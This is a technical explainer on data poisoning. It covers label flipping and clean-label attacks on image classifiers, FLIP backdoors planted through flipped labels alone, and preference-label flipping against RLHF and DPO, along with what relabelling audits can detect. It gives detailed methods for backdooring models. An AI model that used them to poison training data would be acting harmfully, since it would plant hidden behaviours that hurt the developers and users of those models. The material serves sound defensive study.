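# Label-flipping and clean-label poisoning, and what expert relabelling audits can catch

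## What label flipping and clean-label poisoning are

Label flipping and clean-label poisoning are two kinds of data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels on some examples and leaves the examples untouched. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker keeps the labels and alters the examples so slightly that a person would still label them the same way. Having experts relabel part of a dataset can therefore reveal flipped labels but not clean-label poisoning, because the experts would agree with the labels on the altered examples.

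### How a model learns from labels

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into "dog", "cat" and "truck". Its developers assemble a training set, a large collection of inputs that each have a label (the name of the input's class), and run an algorithm that searches for a sorting rule to fit it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this the training stage in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In the deployment stage that follows, the model sorts new, unlabelled inputs.

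Most image classifiers are neural networks. During training, the network computes a score for every class from a picture's pixels. A loss function measures how far those scores are from the picture's recorded label, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) slightly to reduce the loss. This repeats over many passes through the training set. To compute the scores, the network first turns each picture into a list of numbers, a point in "feature space", where similar pictures lie close together. The last layer draws the boundaries between classes in that space.

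The training algorithm treats each label as correct. If a picture of a dog is labelled "cat", training adjusts the weights so that the model classifies that picture, and to some extent similar pictures, as cats.

### One dog, three attacks

Researchers often test these attacks on CIFAR-10, a dataset Krizhevsky created with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton. Krizhevsky describes it as 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 of them for training. For example, a photograph of a dog in the dataset has the label "dog".

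An attacker who flips labels changes "dog" to "cat" and does nothing else.

An attacker who uses clean-label poisoning leaves the correct label "dog" on a picture of a dog but changes the pixels, so that a model ties the label to something that isn't a dog. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) altered dog pictures so that each landed beside a particular fish in feature space. A model that learned to call the altered picture a dog then called that fish a dog too. The change can be faint even when it covers nearly the whole picture. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) used a wave pattern that changes 951 of a picture's 1,024 pixels, none by more than 6 steps on a scale of 255.

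Dirty-label poisoning changes both the image and its label. The attacker stamps a small patch on a picture of a dog and labels it "cat", so that the model learns to associate the patch with cats. This is the standard way to plant a hidden behaviour. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces it to BadNets, an attack that needed only a few stamped and relabelled pictures.

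| Attack | Picture in the training set | Label on file | Label an honest expert would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original dog | dog | dog |
| Label flipping | Original dog | cat | dog |
| Clean-label poisoning | Faintly altered dog | dog | dog |
| Dirty-label poisoning | Dog with a patch | cat | dog |

An attacker can alter an input $x$ to $T(x)$, replace its label $y$ with a false label $y'$, or do both. Label flipping turns the original pair $(x, y)$ into $(x, y')$, clean-label poisoning turns it into $(T(x), y)$, and dirty-label poisoning turns it into $(T(x), y')$. The poison rate is the share of training items that the attacker has changed. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) divides attacks the same way but calls them label-only, feature-only and label-feature attacks. Some authors call any attack that changes labels "dirty-label", which would include label flipping.

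### What the attacker is after

The crudest aim is to make the model worse at everything. An attacker can do this by flipping labels at random, without knowing anything about the model, though NIST notes that this may require poisoning a large percentage of the data. The owner will also usually notice, because accuracy on test data drops. Correctly labelled data can do the same damage. NIST describes a 2008 attack on spam filters in which the attacker wrote spam full of words from legitimate mail. The messages were correctly labelled "spam", and the filter learned from them to block legitimate mail.

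A more careful attacker wants the model to misclassify one chosen input, such as one person's face or one piece of malware, and otherwise work as before. An attacker who controls the labels can do this easily by adding that input to the training set under a false label. Shafahi and colleagues tested an attack that doesn't need that control. They retrained the last layer of a ready-made image network to tell dogs from fish, using 900 pictures of each. For each of 1,099 target test pictures, they added one altered, correctly labelled picture to the training set. The model misclassified the target in all 1,099 runs, while its overall accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. The researchers acknowledge that the conditions favoured the attack, because the retrained layer had more adjustable weights than there were training pictures. When they retrained a whole network, they needed about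 50 altered pictures and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

The remaining aim is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. A backdoored model might classify ordinary trucks correctly but label any truck with the trigger on it as a deer. The attack success rate is the share of the attacker's chosen test inputs that the model gets wrong in the intended way. Backdoors require more of the attacker than the other aims because, besides corrupting the training data, someone has to place the trigger on inputs after deployment.

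*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor without putting the trigger in the training pictures, which researchers had long assumed was necessary. Changing 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels (2%) and none of the pictures produced a backdoor with a 99.4% success rate and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Dey and Islam repeated the attack with 1,500 flips. Their model classified 99.7% of trucks bearing the trigger as deer and lost about three points of accuracy on ordinary pictures. An owner who watches only test accuracy could easily mistake a loss that small for a slightly worse training run.

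Clean-label backdoors also exist, but they are harder to plant. Kirci and Gursoy (2025) explain in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* that the poisoned items are correctly labelled, so the model can learn the label from their ordinary content and rely less on the trigger. NIST says that such attacks typically need more poisoned items.

### Who has the access

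Which of these attacks a person can carry out depends on what passes through their hands.

A hired annotator controls only the labels, which is enough for label flipping. Jha and colleagues point to ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million pictures that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled by hand. Anyone can join such a marketplace, and honest workers also make mistakes, so the false labels of colluding annotators can pass for innocent errors. A labelling company is better placed than any of its annotators because it gathers all their work before delivery, and one employee with access to the files can change any label. A data vendor who supplies both pictures and labels could mount all three attacks.

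Unlike annotators, people whose web pages end up in a training set control the inputs, while somebody else assigns the labels. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes outsiders who leave corrupted data online for a scraper to collect from those who can send it straight to the collector, as anyone can send email to a spam filter. NIST considers clean-label poisoning a realistic threat because attackers can control inputs without controlling labels. Its example is malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a shared platform but antivirus software labels them.

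Some website owners already try to poison the data that scrapers collect. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes a project that gives them links to faulty code to hide in their pages, in the hope of damaging language models that train on it. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* reports a joint finding by the Alan Turing Institute, the AI Security Institute and Anthropic that about 250 tampered documents can plant a backdoor in a large language model, whatever the model's size.

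An honest supplier can also lose control of its data. Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* reports that in 2026 attackers breached Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, through malicious code in a widely used software library. The report describes stolen data, not altered labels, but an intruder who can change a supplier's files has the same opportunities to poison them as the supplier.

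### Would an honest expert change the label?

In a label-flipping, or dirty-label, attack, an honest expert looking at the item as it now stands would give it a different label. Kirci and Gursoy give the example of a tweet full of hate speech labelled "no hate speech". A reader would suspect that label at once. In a clean-label attack, the tweet contains no hate speech, so the label fits. Shafahi and colleagues designed their attack to work even when reviewers label every example as it appears to the eye. *HalluProbe* (2026), a paper on backdoor detection, points out that software that looks for labels inconsistent with their inputs also has difficulty detecting clean-label attacks.

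Most papers treat "clean-label" as a yes-or-no property of an attack, and few of them check it with people. Instead they keep the alteration small and assume that a change nobody can see won't change the label anybody would give. That is reasonable for faint changes to pixels. It is much shakier for text, where adding the single word "no" can reverse a sentence. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, therefore propose to measure the property, under the name "human label disagreement". For $M$ poisoned items with inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, where $h(x_i)$ is the label that a human gives, the idea comes to

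$$\text{HLD} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq y_i],$$

the share of poisoned items whose label a human would dispute. (The formula as they print it adds up the matches, not the mismatches, and doesn't divide by the number of items, so anyone who copies it will get a score that runs the wrong way.) A perfect clean-label attack scores 0. If every label is plainly false, the score is 1.

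Real attacks fall between label flipping and clean-label poisoning, and some that are called clean-label produce many examples whose labels readers disagree with. In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*, You and Lowd (2025) asked seven students to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, and compared the majority verdict with the label on file. Some reviews were untouched, and the rest came from ten attacks run as clean-label attacks. The students' verdict matched the label for 92.9% of untouched reviews, 69.2% of reviews from an attack that inserts the phrase "I watch this 3D movie", and 17.7% of reviews from an attack that rewrites sentences to a set grammatical pattern. The rewriting had often destroyed the meaning: "routine, harmless diversion and little else" became "If it's routine, it's not there." You and Lowd suspect that some of the attacks' success came from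 the false labels and not from the trigger.

The percentages are rough because each attack had at most twenty reviews, but samples that small still can't explain a gap between 7% and 82%. An auditor can't assume relabelling is useless against an attack on text just because the attack is called "clean-label". The figure was 7% even for reviews nobody had tampered with, because readers will dispute some labels in any dataset. A disputed label may be an ordinary label error (a wrong label that nobody intended), or the item may be open to more than one reading.

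### A purchased set of 50,000 images

Suppose a company buys 50,000 images in ten classes of 5,000, the same number of images and classes as the CIFAR-10 training set. The vendor used 25 annotators, who labelled 2,000 images each. The company wants to know whether anyone has tampered with the data, but has no trusted copy to compare it with.

A relabelling audit means having experts label a selection of the items again and comparing their labels with the ones on file. If flawless experts relabelled all 50,000 items, they would disagree with all 1,500 labels that someone had flipped, but they would agree with the labels on 1,500 images that someone had instead altered by clean-label poisoning. Zeng and colleagues tested both and found that people detect wrong labels far more readily than altered inputs.

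The example also shows the limits of what a single annotator could do. In Dey and Islam's version of the attack that turns dogs into cats, 1,416 of the 1,500 flips fell on pictures of dogs. If the vendor shuffled the images before handing them out, each annotator saw only about 200 dogs. At least eight annotators would have to act together to make that many flips, and they would have to mislabel almost nine in ten of the dogs they saw. They also would not be assigned most of the pictures the attack selects, because it selects from the whole set. But one person at the vendor with write access to the finished label file could make all 1,500 changes.

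## How label-flipping attacks choose which labels to change

### Random flips

Suppose someone at the vendor picks 1,500 of the 50,000 images at random and gives each a random wrong label. About 150 of them are dogs, and roughly 17 of those get each of the nine wrong labels, such as "cat" or "truck". The other 4,850 dogs keep their label, so a network that learns the most common label for dog-like pictures still learns "dog".

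This holds at far higher rates too. Let the attacker replace each label with probability $p$, choosing evenly among the wrong classes. With $K$ classes, a dog keeps its label with probability $1-p$ and receives any particular wrong label with probability $p/(K-1)$. "Dog" remains the most common label for dogs as long as

$$1-p > \frac{p}{K-1}, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad p < \frac{K-1}{K}.$$

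With ten classes the limit is 90%. Priebe, Huang and colleagues proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) that below this limit certain deep networks approach the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve, without any special treatment of the noise. Their proof applies as the training set grows without bound, so it doesn't guarantee much about a particular set of 50,000 examples.

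This tolerance also appears in practice. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and still got test accuracy above 90%. If random labels fall evenly on the ten digits, the true label appears only about 11 times in every 101, and each false one about 10 times. Learning from such noisy labels required a larger training set. The networks also tolerated wrong labels that favoured easily confused classes.

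An attacker who wants a model to classify trucks as deer can pick trucks at random and label them "deer". Jha and colleagues tested this method as a baseline for their own attack, using a faint wave pattern as the trigger. With 1,500 flips, the model classified 23.0% of trucks bearing the trigger as deer.

Even that figure overstates the method's success. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures fell from 92.4% to 90.0%, a loss of about 234 of the 10,000 test images. If all of those were trucks, they would make up 23% of the 1,000 test trucks, the same share that the trigger supposedly converted. The trigger probably did nothing, and the model had become worse at recognising trucks. The two shares stay close at every number of flips tested, up to 5,000, when every truck in the training set is labelled "deer". At that point the measured success rate is 94.9%, but overall accuracy has fallen to 83.0%,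 a drop any owner would notice.

### Flips that work together

Early work on cleverer ways to choose flips targeted support vector machines (SVMs), classifiers that draw a boundary between two classes and try to leave a wide gap on either side. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011) was a preliminary study of how well SVMs withstand deliberate label tampering. A year later, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, asked which labels an attacker should flip when the number of flips is fixed.

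The researchers' smallest example has 100 training points on a plane, in two classes, and the attacker may flip the labels of 20. An attacker might naturally choose the points nearest the boundary, since the classifier is least sure of those. The researchers compared this with flipping random points, flipping the points furthest from the boundary, and using an algorithm that chooses all 20 together. They measured the error on 800 new points, for two patterns of data and two kinds of SVM.

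| Data and boundary | No flips | Random | Nearest | Furthest | Chosen together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pattern, straight boundary | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Linear pattern, curved boundary | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Parabolic pattern, straight boundary | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Parabolic pattern, curved boundary | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

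Flipping labels far from the decision boundary did more harm than flipping labels near it in all four cases. Flips near the boundary did clearly more harm than random flips in only one of the four.

Flipping a label adds more to an SVM's loss when the point lies far inside its own class than when it lies near the boundary. For a point with true class $y$ (either $+1$ or $-1$) and classifier score $f(x)$, the loss is $\max(0,\, 1 - y f(x))$. A point of class $+1$ close to the boundary, with a score of 0.2, has a loss of 0.8 under the true label and 1.2 under the false one, so the flip adds only 0.4. A point of the same class with a score of 3 goes from a loss of 0 to a loss of 4. Training can therefore reduce the total loss much more by moving the boundary to fit the distant point's false label.

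The attacker has to judge the flips as a set, because every flip moves the boundary and a point that looked like a good choice may add little once the others are flipped. Flipping the most distant points still isn't the best plan, since the attacker ranks them against the classifier as it was before the attack. Trying every set is impractical because there are more than $7 \times 10^{30}$ ways to choose 20 points from 300. Xiao and colleagues gave up on an exhaustive search after a month on a 12-core machine.

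Their algorithm instead looks for false labels that the original classifier fits badly and the retrained classifier fits well. It alternates between fitting a classifier to the current labels and choosing new labels to suit that classifier, and takes about three seconds for 300 points. On ten real datasets with 200 training points each, 20 flips often raised the error of an SVM with a curved boundary to 50%, no better than random guessing. The accuracy of an SVM modified to withstand random label noise also fell sharply.

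Xiao and colleagues compare flipping the labels of points nearest the decision boundary to the mistakes of a careless annotator, who mislabels hard items. They compare flipping the furthest points to the work of a malicious annotator, who mislabels easy ones. At least for this kind of model, that should help an audit, because false labels are probably easiest for a reader to dispute on easy items.

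### FLIP: three steps to a backdoor

The SVM attacks raise the overall error rate, which makes them noticeable. FLIP, the attack that Jha and colleagues devised, also chooses flips by their joint effect on training, but uses them to plant a backdoor. The trigger never appears in the training pictures, so the false labels have to push the network's weights to roughly where they would have gone if it had.

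The attacker first poisons a private copy of the dataset with an ordinary dirty-label attack. For the truck-to-deer attack on CIFAR-10, the attacker stamps the trigger on copies of all 5,000 truck images, labels them "deer" and adds them to the clean data. The attacker then trains a network on this dataset and saves its weights at intervals. Jha and colleagues call this network an expert model. It has the backdoor, but the attacker can't give it to the victim, who will accept only labels and train their own model.

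Next, the attacker looks for labels that would make training on the clean pictures follow the expert's path. These are soft labels, which divide the weight among several classes (70% truck and 30% deer, for example). Starting from one of the saved sets of weights, $\theta_k$, the attacker takes two separate training steps:

- One step uses the batch of pictures that the expert trained on, stamped trucks included, and leads to weights $\theta_{k+1}$.
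- The other uses the same batch with clean trucks in place of the stamped ones and with the soft labels attached, and leads to weights $\phi_{k+1}$.

The mismatch between the two is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \phi_{k+1} \rVert^2}{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \theta_k \rVert^2}.$$

The denominator keeps the large early steps of training from dominating this mismatch. The attacker adjusts the soft labels to reduce the mismatch, moves to another saved set of weights and repeats. If the mismatch were zero at every step, anyone who trained on the clean pictures with these labels would end up with the expert's weights, including the backdoor. In practice the match is imperfect, so the two training paths drift apart.

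Finally, the attacker has to turn the soft labels into ordinary ones, since an annotator can give each picture only one class. Each soft label comes from a list of raw scores, called logits, with one per class. For each image, the attacker computes

$$\text{score} = \text{highest wrong logit} - \text{correct logit}.$$

Suppose a model's outputs for one truck image are 2.0 for "truck", 3.5 for "deer" and less for every other class. The image's score is the highest wrong-class output minus the correct-class output, which is 1.5. Another truck image, with 4.0 for "truck" and 1.0 for "deer", scores $-3.0$. The attacker ranks the whole training set by this score and relabels the top $m$ images, each as the wrong class with the highest output.

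Resemblance to the trigger does little to explain why some trucks are more useful to the attack than others. When Jha and colleagues flipped the labels of the 1,500 trucks whose pixels best matched the wave pattern, they reached 32.0% success, against 99.8% for FLIP. They found that FLIP's labels at first produce training steps in the same direction as those from clean data. After about 200 batches, a little less than one pass through the data, the steps shift to match those that pictures stamped with the trigger would have caused. The researchers suspect some intrinsic relationship between certain pictures and the trigger, but they don't identify it.

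The attack requires little computing time. Jha and colleagues averaged over 50 expert models in their main experiments, but a single expert gave 99.5% success with 1,500 flipped labels. They estimate that an attacker using one expert would need about 10 minutes of computing for the expert and 40 minutes for the labels on one graphics processor.

### How many flips it takes

In October 2026, Dey and Islam achieved 99.7% success with 1,500 truck-to-deer flips (3% of the labels), averaged over three training runs. Flips they generated for three other pairs of classes achieved 99.4% for cars to trucks, 94.7% for dogs to cats and 94.4% for cats to dogs. The dog-to-cat figure slightly overstates the effect of the flips, because a model trained on clean labels already classifies 6.1% of dogs with the trigger as cats.

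An attacker can succeed with far fewer flipped labels. For the wave pattern, Jha and colleagues report success rates of 12.4% with 150 flips, 54.9% with 300 and 87.2% with 500. A more conspicuous trigger, a small black-and-white patch in each corner of the picture, reached 95.3% with 300 flips, or 0.6% of the labels, while accuracy fell by half a percentage point. An audit designed to find a 3% attack could easily miss one this small.

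The evidence for the corner-patch trigger is weaker than the evidence for the wave trigger. Dey and Islam got 32.4% success with 1,500 flips, compared with 99.9% in the original paper, but they stamped one corner instead of four, so their test was not a proper replication.

FLIP is much less effective in some settings. With a trigger of only three altered pixels, 1,500 flips gave 29.9% success, about as poor as random flipping. Success was 69.5% against a larger network, VGG-19, and levelled off at 57.0% on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with more classes. It was 40.2% when the victim retrained only the last layer of a large vision model that someone else had trained on other pictures. Building a classifier that way is common, so the near-perfect figures overstate the danger to many buyers. But a backdoor that works two times in five is still useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly.

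### Where the flips fall

Dey and Islam found that 1,297 of the 1,500 flips in the truck-to-deer attack changed the label of a truck, and 1,209 of the new labels were "deer". The dog-to-cat attack was even more concentrated, with "cat" making up 1,499 of the new labels.

If the 50,000 purchased images carried the truck-to-deer flips, a quarter of all the trucks would have false labels, while most other classes would look almost clean. If the vendor had promised 5,000 images per class, the company could detect the attack's effect on the class totals by counting the labels, because about 3,700 to 3,900 images would be marked "truck" and 6,000 to 6,200 marked "deer". The attacker could restore the totals by relabelling about 1,200 deer as trucks, but that would nearly double the number of false labels.

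The method can also spread its flips across classes and labels, because the score ranks the whole training set, not just the trucks, and each flipped image gets the wrong class with the highest logit. In the truck-to-deer attack, 203 of the flipped images were not trucks and 291 of the new labels were not "deer". Dey and Islam warn against defences that assume all the poison is in one class or shares one label. Jha and colleagues also ran a version whose trigger makes the model classify images of any class as deer, and it reached 95.6% success with 1,500 flips.

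An attack's success depends more on how much of the training set the attacker can see than on which network the attacker uses to compute the labels. Labels computed for one network (ResNet-32) worked almost as well on a larger, related one (ResNet-18), with 98.0% success. Success fell sharply when the attacker could see only part of the training set. Each annotator of the purchased set saw 4% of the images, at random if the vendor shuffled them, so the share of the data an attacker sees can be converted into a number of colluding annotators.

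| Share of the images the attacker sees | Annotators who would have to collude | Success with 1,500 flips |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 21.8% |
| 40% | 10 | 74.1% |
| 60% | 15 | 92.4% |
| 80% | 20 | 98.5% |
| 100% | 25, or one person with the whole file | 99.8% |

Five colluding annotators would do no better than someone flipping trucks at random. FLIP is mainly a threat from whoever holds the assembled dataset, and an audit that only compares annotators with one another is looking in the wrong place for it. (These results are for the wave pattern. A stronger trigger might need fewer conspirators.)

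Labels can also come from a model. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a "student" network on clean pictures with usually soft labels from a "teacher" network. Developers had regarded this as a protection against backdoors, and there was some evidence for that view. When an ordinary backdoored teacher responded to the trigger 99.9% of the time, its student responded 0.2% of the time.

Jha and colleagues bypassed the protection by giving the student a mixture of the true labels and the soft labels from FLIP's second step. In one test, the backdoor worked 99.0% of the time when the true label made up 80% of the mixture, and 25.3% of the time when it made up 90%. In both mixtures the true class has the largest share of every label, so an expert who checked each picture against its top class would find no errors. An auditor of soft labels has to check how the rest of the weight is distributed.

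### Flipping preferences

Developers train language models on preference labels, which record which of two answers to a prompt an annotator thought was better. The model learns to produce answers like the preferred ones. An attacker who works as an annotator can flip these labels without changing the prompt or the answers. A flipped preference is harder to identify as wrong than a truck labelled "deer", because honest people often disagree about which answer is better.

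The usual way to learn from these comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a numerical reward and that the gap between two rewards determines how often people prefer one answer to the other. For prompt $x$ with answers $y$ and $z$,

$$\Pr[y \text{ preferred to } z] = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,z)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If $y$'s reward is higher by 2, the probability is 88%. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to the recorded preferences and then train the language model to earn a high reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

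In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) worked out the fewest label flips needed to make the victim learn a reward model the attacker has chosen. They start with a simple reward model in which a fixed network turns each answer into $n$ features and the reward is a weighted sum of them, so training only has to find the weights.

Let $\theta_i$ be the probability that the label on comparison $i$ favours the first answer, and let $\Delta_i$ be the first answer's features minus the second's. With reward weights $w$, training stops where the slope of the loss is zero, which happens when

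$$\sum_i \theta_i \Delta_i = \sum_i \sigma(w \cdot \Delta_i)\, \Delta_i.$$

The labels affect the reward model only through the sum on the left, which is a list of $n$ numbers. Any two sets of labels with the same sum therefore produce the same reward model.

An attacker can exploit this to flip fewer labels. Suppose a reward model has one feature and three comparisons, with feature differences of 1, 1 and 2, and every label favours the first answer. Flipping the first two labels lowers the sum by 2. Flipping only the third also lowers it by 2, so the attacker gets the same result with one flip instead of two.

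With thousands of comparisons, a computer has to find the savings. Write $\theta_O$ for the original label probabilities, $\theta_A$ for those of some existing attack, and $\Phi$ for the matrix whose columns are the $\Delta_i$. The attacker looks for the smallest change $\zeta$ that has the same effect as the existing attack:

$$\min_\zeta \lVert \zeta \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi\zeta = \Phi(\theta_A - \theta_O), \quad -\theta_O \le \zeta \le 1 - \theta_O.$$

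The last condition keeps every probability between 0 and 1. The problem is a convex programme, so any local minimum is also a global one, and standard software can solve it. The solution usually contains fractions, so the attacker rounds it to whole flips, which loses some of the intended effect.

The attack needs fewer flips as the data grows relative to the number of features, because the programme has $N$ unknowns, one per comparison, but only $n$ equations to satisfy. If $N$ is much larger than $n$, the attacker can choose from many equivalent sets of flips. In simulations, this reduced the number of flips once there were about five comparisons per feature. For Llama-2-7b, a language model with 4,096 such features, that is roughly 20,000 comparisons. With more features, the attack needs more flips, provided the features stay fixed during training.

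Kusaka and colleagues then tested the method on real language models, using an existing attack that flips 5% of the preferences to make answers longer. On PKU-SafeRLHF, with about 74,000 comparisons, their method cut the number of flips by 8% to 13%, depending on the model. On HH-RLHF, with about 161,000, it cut them by 20% to 30%. It did not reduce the number of flips on a set of 3,820 comparisons, which had more features than comparisons.

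The larger reductions in flipped labels weakened the attack. On HH-RLHF, the original attack made answers from Phi-3.5-mini 55% longer on average, and the version with fewer flips made them 27% longer. For Llama-2-7b, the increase fell from 108% to 87%. Part of the reason may be that these experiments retrained whole models, including their features, while the mathematics assumes that the features stay fixed. The method also assumes that the attacker can see the full labelled dataset, which an ordinary annotator can't.

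### What a single flip does in DPO

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) found a similarly simple structure for DPO in log-linear models, where an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features. Let $v$ be the preferred answer's features minus the other answer's, and let $\theta$ now stand for the model's weights. The loss on one comparison is $-\log\sigma(z)$ with $z = \beta(\theta \cdot v - b)$, where $\beta$ is a constant set by the developer and $b$ comes from the model before training.

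The gradient of this loss (the direction and strength of its pull on the weights) is $-\beta(1-\sigma(z))\,v$. After a flip, the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(-z)$ and its gradient $\beta\sigma(z)\,v$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\beta\sigma(z)\,v + \beta(1-\sigma(z))\,v = \beta v.$$

The terms containing $\theta$ cancel, so a flip shifts the gradient by the same vector throughout training. The attacker can calculate that vector before training begins.

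The attacker first decides which weights the model should end up with and computes the gradient $g^\dagger$ of the clean loss at those weights. Training will settle there if the flips cancel that gradient, so the attacker needs a set of comparisons whose flips would shift the gradient by a total of $-g^\dagger$. Since no single shift can be longer than $2\beta$, an exact attack needs at least $\lVert g^\dagger \rVert / 2\beta$ flips. Yang and colleagues also derive conditions under which no set of $K$ flips can reach a given target. A dataset that meets such a condition is safe from that attack, but one that fails it isn't necessarily vulnerable.

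Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. One of the two algorithms takes a greedy shortcut. It picks the comparison whose shift best lines up with what remains to be cancelled, subtracts that shift and repeats. The other algorithm is slower and searches for the smallest set directly.

To test the two algorithms, the researchers took 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, secretly chose seven, and set the target to the result of flipping their labels. Both algorithms identified exactly those seven, the greedy one in about a seventh of a millisecond. On a scale where zero means identical behaviour, the attacked model was 0.224 away from a cleanly trained one. In the tests on this dataset, attacked models ended up about 0.012 from the intended target.

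The test shows that an attacker can find a good set of flips when one exists, but the researchers built the target from the flips, so it doesn't show that seven would be enough for a target someone actually wanted. Seven flips in 50 labels is also 14%. Language models in use are not log-linear. When training also changes the features, the shift from a flip depends on the current weights, so the attacker can't compute it once and reuse it.

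### Training that withstands flipped preferences

A defender can also use the fixed shift. In October 2026 the same three researchers published a defence, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. It calculates how far each comparison could move training if someone had flipped its label, $\beta\lVert v \rVert$, and removes the $K$ comparisons with the largest values, without trying to work out which labels are false. Flipping a label reverses $v$ but doesn't change its length, so an attacker who controls only the labels can't influence which comparisons the defence removes. A gentler version keeps all the comparisons but gives the riskiest ones less weight.

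They tested both defences on 160,000 comparisons with 30% of the labels flipped, which they describe as a stress test rather than an estimate of what real attackers do. They used KL divergence to measure how far the resulting model's probability distribution lay from that of a model trained on clean labels. When the attacker flipped the comparisons with the largest possible effect, ordinary DPO had a divergence of 0.155. Removal lowered this to 0.018, and reduced weighting lowered it to 0.064. But that attack favours the defence, since it flips exactly the kind of comparison that the defence removes.

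The gains were much smaller against the greedy attack, which chooses flips to reach a particular target, and most of the damage remained. For this attack, the researchers combined their methods with regularisation, which penalises moving the weights far from their starting point. Regularised DPO alone scored 0.1296. Adding removal lowered the score to 0.1176, an improvement of 9.3%, and adding reduced weighting lowered it to 0.1232, an improvement of 4.9%.

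The defence also requires the dataset's owner to set $K$, an upper limit on the number of flips, usually without knowing what it should be. If $K$ is too low, the mathematical guarantee no longer applies. If it is too high, the owner discards honest comparisons, which for small attacks can do more harm than the flips would have done.

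## How clean-label poisoning works when every label is correct

An attacker who can alter pictures but not labels has a harder task than one who flips labels, because every poisoned picture must still belong to its labelled class. Clean-label attacks exploit the difference between how a picture looks to a person and where a network places it in feature space.

### Feature collision

To make a model mistake one particular fish (the target) for a dog, Shafahi and colleagues start from a photograph of a dog (the base) and search for a picture $x$ that minimises

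$$\lVert f(x) - f(t) \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert x - b \rVert^2,$$

where $t$ is the target, $b$ is the base and $f$ gives a picture's position in feature space. The first term is small when the poison lies close to the fish in feature space, and the second is small when its pixels are close to the dog's. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance. The search alternates between moving the poison's features towards the target's and pulling its pixels back towards the base.

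A two-dimensional example shows what happens when a model trains on the poison. Suppose the training set has a dog image at $(-2, 0)$ in feature space and a fish image at $(2, 0)$. A classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from both has its boundary at the vertical line $z_1 = 0$, with fish on the right. The target, a fish image that isn't in the training set, lies at $(1.2, 2.9)$, so the model classifies it correctly.

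Now the attacker adds a poison at $(1, 3)$ with the correct label "dog". The old boundary puts it among the fish, so training has to move the boundary. The separating line furthest from the training points is now the diagonal $z_2 = z_1$, with dogs above it. This 45-degree turn puts the target on the dog side, so the model classifies that fish as a dog. The training dog and the training fish stay on their own sides.

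The feature space in Shafahi and colleagues' experiments had 2,048 dimensions. A single poisoned example rotated the decision boundary by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the data. The model's median confidence in the wrong class was 99.6%.

This works with one picture only if $f$ stays fixed, as it does when the victim retrains only the last layer. The researchers also retrained every layer of a network, using a picture of a frog altered to have nearly the same features as an aeroplane. The early layers changed and put the poison back among the frogs, while the aeroplane stayed where it was and the boundary hardly moved. To prevent this, the researchers blended a faint copy of the target, at up to 30% opacity, into each of 50 different base pictures. The network could not easily separate so many poisons from the target, and the target often moved into their class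 in feature space.

### Attacks on an unknown network

Feature collision also requires the attacker to know the victim's network. Two networks trained on the same pictures place them differently in feature space, so a poison that is close to the target in one may be far from it in the other. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, tried to make the poisons collide with the target in many networks at once. With so many constraints, traces of the target, such as a fish's tail in a picture of a hook, began to appear in the poison images.

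Their alternative is to surround the target with poisons. In the two-dimensional example, two poisons at $(0, 3)$ and $(2.4, 2.8)$ would replace the single one. Each is about 1.2 from the target, compared with 0.2 for the single poison, but the target lies exactly halfway between them. Any straight boundary that puts both poisons on the dog side also puts the target there.

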